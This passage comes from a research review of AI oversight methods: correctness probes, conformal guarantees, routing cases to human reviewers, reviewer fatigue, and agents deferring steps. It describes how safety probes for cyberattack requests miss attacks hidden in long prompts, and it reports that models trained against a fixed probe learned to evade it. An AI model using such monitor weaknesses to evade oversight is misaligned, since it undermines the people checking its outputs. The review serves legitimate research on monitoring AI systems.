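*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) examined cases in which a model's judgement of an answer conflicted with the truth. The signal that worked across tasks followed the model's judgement more closely than it followed the truth, and the signal associated with the truth often reversed on a new task. This fits a finding by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues that questions to which a model replied "I don't know" had some of the lowest probe scores. If this pattern is general, a probe on a new task will mostly give an operator information they could get by asking the model whether it is sure, and it will miss many confident errors. But the evidence comes from a selected sample of confident judgements and from simple linear directions, so other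 probes may do better.

Even a probe that predicts how a model will judge its own answer may transfer from one task to another but not in reverse. Kumaran and colleagues trained probes to predict whether Gemma would label its own answer wrong. A probe trained on a task about whether one sentence follows from another had an AUROC of 0.934 on trivia, but a probe trained on trivia reached only 0.587 on the sentence task.

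A method for building probes can work on many tasks even if each trained probe works on only one. Subramani and colleagues trained new probes for each of six models on three tasks, then scored how well the probes guided decisions to trust an answer. On multiple-choice exam questions, the best probes averaged 0.83, compared with 0.79 for the best recalibrated output probability. The lead was larger when errors were serious (0.80 compared with 0.74) and larger still for calls to software tools.

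The probes barely beat recalibration on summaries of scientific papers. The recalibrated output probability was nearly the same for every summary, so neither it nor the probes could do much to separate good summaries from bad ones. The researchers counted a summary as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference summary. This crude test may have limited every method.

### Longer inputs

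Changing the length of the input can make a probe fail even when the task stays the same. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. One probe, trained on short prompts, missed 10% of short attack requests but 88% of those in very long prompts. A simpler probe that averaged activations over the whole prompt missed 14% of the short requests and 99% of those in very long prompts.

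Averaging dilutes a short request in hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code. The first probe also flagged none of the harmless long prompts, so its scores may have fallen for all long inputs. In that case, a lower threshold for long prompts might have caught some of the missed attacks. Wang's probe for financial answers also averages activations, so it might miss short mistakes in long answers, but nobody seems to have tested this.

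Training on long prompts reduced the miss rate on them to about 1%, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. A redesigned probe, which used the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, missed 3% when trained only on short prompts. These results come from test sets, some built from user traffic, and don't show how often the deployed probes make mistakes.

### What a conformal guarantee promises

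Conformal prediction can use any score, internal or not, to build a set of plausible answers to each question. The set is guaranteed to contain a correct answer with probability at least 1 − α, where the operator chooses α. The operator could release an answer if it is the only one in the set and defer the question otherwise.

Suppose α is 10% and the operator has 99 past questions with known answers. Each right answer gets a score for how implausible it looked, and the 90th-lowest score becomes the threshold. The set for a new question contains every candidate answer scoring at or below the threshold. If the new question is like the old ones, its right answer is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90 and therefore in the set.

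This argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the old and new questions is equally likely. If the new questions come from a harder subject, their right answers will tend to look less plausible, and the 90% chance is no longer guaranteed.

Even without a shift, the guarantee applies to all questions together, not to the released answers alone. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sets lack a right answer. If 500 sets contain a single answer, which is released, and all 100 failures are among them, 20% of the released answers are wrong. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested this kind of rule under changed conditions with α at 10%, and the error rates among answered questions were 24.5% and 12.1% for two models.

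Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, tested whether an internal score makes the sets more reliable. At each layer, they used the output layer to measure how much the question reduces the model's uncertainty about an answer:

I = H(answer without the question) − H(answer with the question)

H is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens at that layer. The method sums I over all layers, rescales the total, and gives it the same weight as the share of samples with that answer.

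The researchers then set the threshold on one academic subject and tested it on another. The sets lacked a right answer for 11.9% of questions and averaged 1.80 answers, compared with 14.4% and 2.17 answers for a method based on outputs. All five models improved on both measures. The gains were smaller on medical questions, where the subject did not change.

Wang and colleagues say that their score doesn't restore the guarantee under distribution shift. The score is also less suited to deferral than the results suggest, because its internal part is rescaled by comparing each sampled response only with others to the same question. That part therefore gives little information about which questions a model is likely to get wrong.

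### Output confidence under the same changes

Supporters of internal signals can reply that output confidence also gets worse when conditions change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that analyze satellite images. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the excess error from ranking predictions by confidence, compared with a perfect ranking, rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 under shift. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) also found that confidence became a poorer guide to errors as conditions changed, in tests that included cancer detection on images from a different hospital.

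The decline isn't always severe. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on one collection of long factual answers and applied them to another, where error rates still roughly matched the targets.

The choice between the signals therefore depends on the new task. The trivia probe beat stated confidence on most unfamiliar factual questions, but output scores usually beat Wang's probe when it was trained on one set of financial questions and tested on another. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) found that probes often lost their calibration advantage on unfamiliar code and factual questions. Unlike a probe, output confidence has no trained direction that can reverse, so low confidence usually still indicates a higher risk of error, although Althoubi found a possible exception in token probabilities. Reasoning length also needs no training, but how well it predicted errors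 varied widely between benchmarks.

### Access, labels and updates

An operator needs the weights or the provider's help to read a model's activations. The observer method in *Grounding Probes* avoids this by running a closed model's text through a small open model and reading the small model's activations instead. Its AUROC was 0.879 to 0.894 on RAGTruth, but *PARALLAX* found every method it tested close to chance on that dataset, so the result needs repeating. The small model's activations also contain no direct record of how the closed model reached its answer.

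Each new task requires labels, even for output confidence if the operator wants a guaranteed error rate. If n released answers contain no errors, the highest error rate consistent with this at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 25 checked answers contain no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is still 11.3%. Establishing a 10% limit takes at least 29 answers, even if all of them are correct. In Salem and colleagues' tests on a new set of questions, Llama-3.1-8B could release none of its answers with 25 labels from that set, 28% with 50 and 70% with 500. Training a probe takes additional labels, though a few dozen to a few hundred may be enough.

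Updating the model can also make probes perform worse. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested probes for properties such as harmful content and private information. Storing the model's weights at lower precision reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1–3% of cases, while further training did so in 43–54%. In a follow-up test, Duan repaired all 111 damaged probes without new labels by running the same texts through both versions of the model and mapping the new activations back to the old ones.

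Such a repair may restore the ranking but not the threshold. When Shire and Kim tried it, the share of harmless prompts flagged was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests with one type of map and in 13 of 27 with another. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts worked better and needed no new labels.

An error probe is harder to maintain than a probe for harmful prompts. A harmless prompt stays harmless after an update, but the updated model may get different questions wrong, so the operator has to mark new answers as right or wrong. Carmichael found that similar models can differ greatly in how much a probe adds, which is another reason to retest after replacing a model. A signal may also become less reliable if it is used as a training target. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), models trained against a fixed probe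 learned to evade it, although updated probes could still detect harmful content.

Operators can watch for all these failures by having reviewers check a small random sample of the answers that the threshold would release. If the error rate among those answers rises from 5% to 15%, a sample of 100 will contain about 15 errors instead of five. Operators can then use the reviewed answers to help reset the threshold or retrain the probe.

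## Do people do better than the model on the cases they are sent?

Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems whose work people find hard to judge. Google DeepMind calls it amplified oversight, because "scalable" can also refer to checking many outputs. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the aim is for people to give good feedback even to an AI more capable than they are, partly by using the AI to make the reasons for its output understandable.

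Routing is another tool for this. It relies on people and AI making different mistakes, so that each can decide the cases the other would get wrong.

### A fact-checking experiment

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested routing at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses to users. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict. The researchers also had 475 people, recruited through the website Prolific, check the same sentences without the AI's help.

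The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote among them. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote did better, with 71.3% right compared with the AI's 60.5%. These figures imply that on the other 1,638 sentences, the AI was right about 92% of the time and the majority vote about 82%.

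Using the majority vote for the 280 sentences and the AI for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. People did 10.8 points better than the AI on those 280, which were 14.6% of the 1,918 sentences, so overall accuracy rose by about 1.6 points, or about 30 more correct verdicts. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it gave close to the best result on these same sentences, so the gain on new ones might be smaller. A range of other thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone.

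Agreement among up to 50 runs is an output signal, so the experiment doesn't show whether a probe or a computation measure would have chosen better cases.

### What reviewers see

In a second round, separate groups of about 72 people saw different parts of the AI's work. Some saw only the search results and selected quotations, while others also saw its reasoning, verdict or confidence. A control group worked alone.

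Showing raters only the evidence was the one form of help that clearly improved accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences, raising it from 69.3% to 73.3% for individual raters. Raters who saw only the evidence were right 79.3% of the time when the AI's hidden verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for the control group, and 64.0% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 61.5%. The second difference could be due to chance.

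Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, at 84% to 86%. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people working alone. This over-reliance cancelled most of the benefit. Routing makes over-reliance more harmful because it selects cases on which the AI is often wrong. About 40% of the AI's verdicts on the 280 sentences were wrong, compared with 12% overall.

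Jain and colleagues also tried showing the AI's arguments for both possible verdicts. This avoided over-reliance, but it also didn't help raters when the AI was right. Raters may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as any other form of help.

The researchers then collected enough evidence-assisted ratings to take a majority vote. The vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised total accuracy to 91.3%.

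Some of this improvement probably came from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. The majority vote was 13 points better than in the first round, while evidence had added only four points for individual raters in the side-by-side test. In a later round, individual raters working alone were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%, and routing to them gave an overall accuracy of 90.3%. By then, evidence made no clear difference, and showing the AI's full work with its verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. An operator would need to retest which form of help works best as reviewers gain experience.

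### Tasks on which people help less

Later studies with the same lead researcher found much smaller gains. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people on questions about long documents, science, factual claims and deception. On 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the people's majority vote was right 49.9% of the time. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, about four more right answers than the AI alone, which is too few to distinguish from chance.

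People did worse than the AI even on 122 questions where it was least confident. They were right 28.4% of the time and the AI 37.7%, so sending them all these questions would have reduced accuracy. Most of these questions seem to have been hard for both people and the AI. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor predictor of which ones. On the deception tasks, its AUROC was about 0.50, no better than chance. The participants were not specialists, and specialists might have done better on the science questions.

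In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks on which both people and AI make mistakes. They collected 3,957 questions, many of them about work an overseer of AI might do, such as spotting lies or unsafe plans. A majority vote of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so a perfect router would have been right 78.0% of the time.

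The real routers fell far short of this. The researchers tested 260 combinations of task, confidence score, calibration method and pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the routing rule that did best on the test questions for each combination, average accuracy was 0.3 points below that of the better single source, people or AI. This is a strict comparison, because an operator would have to know in advance which source was better.

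### Corrections and new mistakes

The net effect of reviewers' corrections and mistakes depends on how many of the model's answers were wrong to begin with. Let e be the share of the review pile that the model got wrong. Let k be the share of those errors that people correct, and d the share of the model's right answers that people overturn. The gain per reviewed case is then

gain = e × k − (1 − e) × d

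This equals the model's error rate minus the human's, averaged over the cases sent to people. The optimal deferral rule uses the same difference for each case. The table applies the formula to rates calculated from the two studies' results, assuming the model is wrong on half the cases sent to people.

| Task and help given | Errors corrected (k) | Right answers overturned (d) | Extra right answers per 100 reviews |
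|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking, no help | 61.5% | 28.7% | 16 |
| Fact-checking, evidence only | 64.0% | 20.7% | 22 |
| Safety tasks with Sonnet, no help | 36.7% | 23.7% | 6 |
| Safety tasks with Sonnet, three suggested answers | 20.6% | 16.4% | 2 |
| Safety tasks with Gemini, no help | 36.2% | 22.4% | 7 |
| Safety tasks with Gemini, question split into subtasks | 21.8% | 10.9% | 5 |

The fact-checking rows describe individual raters on low-confidence sentences, and the others describe majority votes on all questions, so the fairest comparisons are within a task. In both comparisons on the safety tasks, people with help from an AI overturned fewer of its right answers but corrected far fewer of its errors. Splitting questions into subtasks raised people's overall accuracy from 62.5% to 64.5% but made them less useful on a set of cases where half the answers were wrong. The researchers caution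 that these comparisons don't prove the help caused the differences.

People without help would improve on Sonnet's answers only if more than 39% of the answers sent to them were wrong. Sonnet got about 35% of all the questions wrong, so random review would do slight harm, but a moderately good signal should easily select a set with more than 39% wrong. Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73, but routing may still have failed because k and d vary between questions. If people correct fewer errors on the questions where the model is unsure, a set with many errors may contain few that they can fix.

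The same rates reduce the value of a better error detector. On FinQA, Wang's probe caught about 24 more errors per 1,000 answers than P(True), with the same number of reviews. Each extra error replaces a right answer among those sent for review, so it adds k + d right decisions on average. Per 1,000 answers, that would be about 24 more right decisions with perfect reviewers, but only about 14 with reviewers who had the rates in the table's third row.

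### Internal signals and real human answers

Xu and colleagues suggested that probes might succeed where confidence had failed. Shi and colleagues tried several internal methods on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. One probe used activations from halfway through the network, taken at the end of a finished answer, to predict whether the answer was right. Another used only the question and was trained on records of whether people and the model had been right, which is closer to what the optimal rule requires. The researchers also trained small additions to the model to estimate its confidence.

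The results varied by task, and no method consistently beat whichever was better alone, people or the model. Routers based on output signals also fell short of this, so the results don't show that probes are worse. The difficulty may be predicting where people do better, whichever signal is used to estimate the model's error. The study tested internal methods on only one model and included no measure of computation.

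### Review costs

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) assumes perfect reviewers, and its accounting also overstates the benefits of routing. The paper describes a trained router for content moderation that combines token probabilities, stated confidence and the model's own reports of unclear evidence or rules. On one test set, it reports that GPT-4o mini cost $38 with this router, $132 with the best single score and $127 with no human review.

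The paper's formula adds a cost for each error the router misses and also subtracts the cost of each error it catches, which counts the caught errors twice. The published figures imply that the router sent 148 cases to review, including about 95 of the 135 errors. The 40 missed errors would cost about $38 and the reviews about $89, for a total of $127. That is much cheaper than using the best single score, which would cost about $230 on the same basis. But even if reviewers caught every error they saw, the router would save nothing compared with having no reviewers, and if they missed a few, it would lose money.

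### Tired reviewers

Sending more cases to a reviewer can also make each review worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands and editing files. Turan labelled 125 possible actions by how dangerous they were, and rules and a language model scored their risk. Actions above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer, who judged the first C actions perfectly. After that, the chance of judging the nth action reliably was

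r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (n − C))

With a capacity C of 25, the reviewer has a 50% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 50th review and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

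In all three cases, reviewing every action let through more dangerous ones than reviewing about two-thirds of the actions. Turan says this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. Mou and colleagues' figures on radiologists give some reason to expect performance to decline during a shift, but they don't show that real reviewers follow this curve.

In the simulation, reviewing a dangerous action is always better than letting it through, because even a tired reviewer catches one in five. The harm comes from safe actions that use up the reviewer's attention before a dangerous one arrives. An operator with a batch of finished answers could avoid much of this by having people review the riskiest first. That is harder with an agent, which has to wait for approval of each action it sends for review.

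Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan asked an AI model to play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The most cautious labelled 45 actions safe, and the most pragmatic labelled 87. These reviewers were also simulated, but the gap shows how much a reviewer's measured accuracy can depend on whose judgement is treated as correct.

### Dividing a fixed number of human labels

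*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) is about how to divide human effort among tasks when the goal is to estimate an average accurately for each task, such as the average answer to a survey question. An AI predicts the answers, and a sample of human answers corrects its estimate.

For each task, let A be the variation in human answers that the AI's predictions leave unexplained. With n human answers, the variance of the estimate is roughly A/n, so each extra answer helps less than the one before. If w is the task's importance and c the cost of an answer, the best allocation makes n proportional to

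√(w × A / c)

In a real survey with 68 questions, A, the unexplained variation, ranged tenfold, from 0.024 to 0.239. If all questions were equally important and costly, the hardest would get only about 3.2 times as many answers as the easiest.

An operator doesn't know A at the start, so the method estimates it as answers arrive and adjusts the allocation. It matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 22.7% fewer human answers on simulated data and up to 4.5% fewer on the survey data.

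An operator could use the principle behind this method to decide how many cases of each kind to check when measuring how often people and the model are wrong. Kinds of case with more variable results would get more checks, but a kind with twice the variability would get less than twice as many. The method doesn't choose which individual decisions to defer.

### Agents and irreversible actions

An agent can make an irreversible mistake, such as deleting the only copy of a file, so a person has to step in before it acts. Lin and colleagues point out that a low confidence score at the end of the task comes too late.

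Scoring each step separately doesn't show how often a whole run will be free of mistakes. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and each step is right 95% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, only 36% of its runs will be free of mistakes, but if they all fall in the same 5% of runs, 95% will be. An agent that reported 95% confidence at every step would be calibrated step by step in both cases, but an operator would need to treat the two cases very differently.

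Lin and colleagues measured stated confidence in four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. Stated confidence didn't consistently do better than a baseline that used only the step number, and averaging over all steps hid overconfidence late in the runs. Lin and colleagues argue that the operator should estimate whether stepping in now would change the outcome. This extends the comparison between human and model error from a single answer to the rest of the task.

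*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii et al., 2026) tested deferring single steps before the agent acts. A smaller model reasons about the situation and proposes an action. If the action's token probabilities show too much uncertainty, a larger model chooses instead. The larger model takes the place of a human reviewer, so the experiment leaves out human error and fatigue.

To decide where to measure uncertainty, the researchers had GPT-5.2 label 2,411 steps as right or wrong. Uncertainty about the action predicted these labels with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.60 to 0.68 for uncertainty about the written reasoning. An operator could therefore wait until the agent has proposed an action, but not yet carried it out, before deciding whether to defer.

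On simulated household tasks, Qwen3-80B succeeded 68.3% of the time on its own. Passing about 15% of its steps to GPT-5.2, chosen by uncertainty, raised this to 80.8%, about the same as using GPT-5.2 for every step (78.3%). Passing steps at random raised it to 77.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from having a stronger model take some of the steps, and the gain from choosing them by uncertainty was small compared with the margins of error.

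The deferrals on these tasks also came mostly late in a run, which Piatrashyn and colleagues attribute to the smaller model becoming more uncertain as it gets further into a failing attempt. A human reviewer would then have to read a long history, and the harmful action might already have happened. On a second task, where the agent moves through a grid, some deferrals came early, probably when the starting position was difficult.

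### Models that decide when to ask

An operator could instead let the model decide when to ask for help. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models weigh the benefits and drawbacks sensibly. Seven open models could answer a multiple-choice question themselves or consult an expert with a stated accuracy. A right answer earned one point whether it came from the model or the expert, but the model lost points for consulting the expert.

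At the highest waiting penalty, 1.5 points, a model that deferred to the expert scored at most −0.5 points, even when the expert was right. A wrong answer of its own scored zero, so deferring was a mistake at any level of confidence. The seven models still deferred on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. In a broader test of 46 models, 16 clearly deferred more than half the time at this penalty.

The models requested help more often when their confidence was low, so their decisions reflected some information about their own errors. But the expert's stated accuracy had little effect on how often they requested it. When there was no penalty for requesting help, raising that accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased requests by 42 to 72 percentage points, based on the models' calibrated confidence. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6. Adding a small penalty for waiting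 made four of the models request help more often, by 12 to 14 points.

Further training reduced the points the models lost through bad decisions by 59% to 87% on new questions, under conditions within the range used for training. However, it made their choices less consistent between conditions in which asking had the same expected score. If an operator changed how a fee was divided between a fixed charge and a charge for waiting, the same model might therefore defer in different cases.

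In a separate test on 2,000 trivia questions, a simple rule outside the model made better deferral decisions than the models did. Eight models could ask an expert model, Qwen3-32B, for an answer. You et al. kept all the answers fixed and applied the optimal deferral rule, which compares the model's confidence with the expert's accuracy minus the penalty for asking. This earned 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than letting the models decide. Replacing each question's confidence with the model's average accuracy did at least as well, gaining 0.185 to 0.276 points. For a given penalty, this second rule sends either every question to the expert or none, so it uses no information about which answers are wrong. The whole improvement in this test came from comparing the model's average accuracy with the expert's and subtracting the penalty, which the models didn't do reliably themselves.
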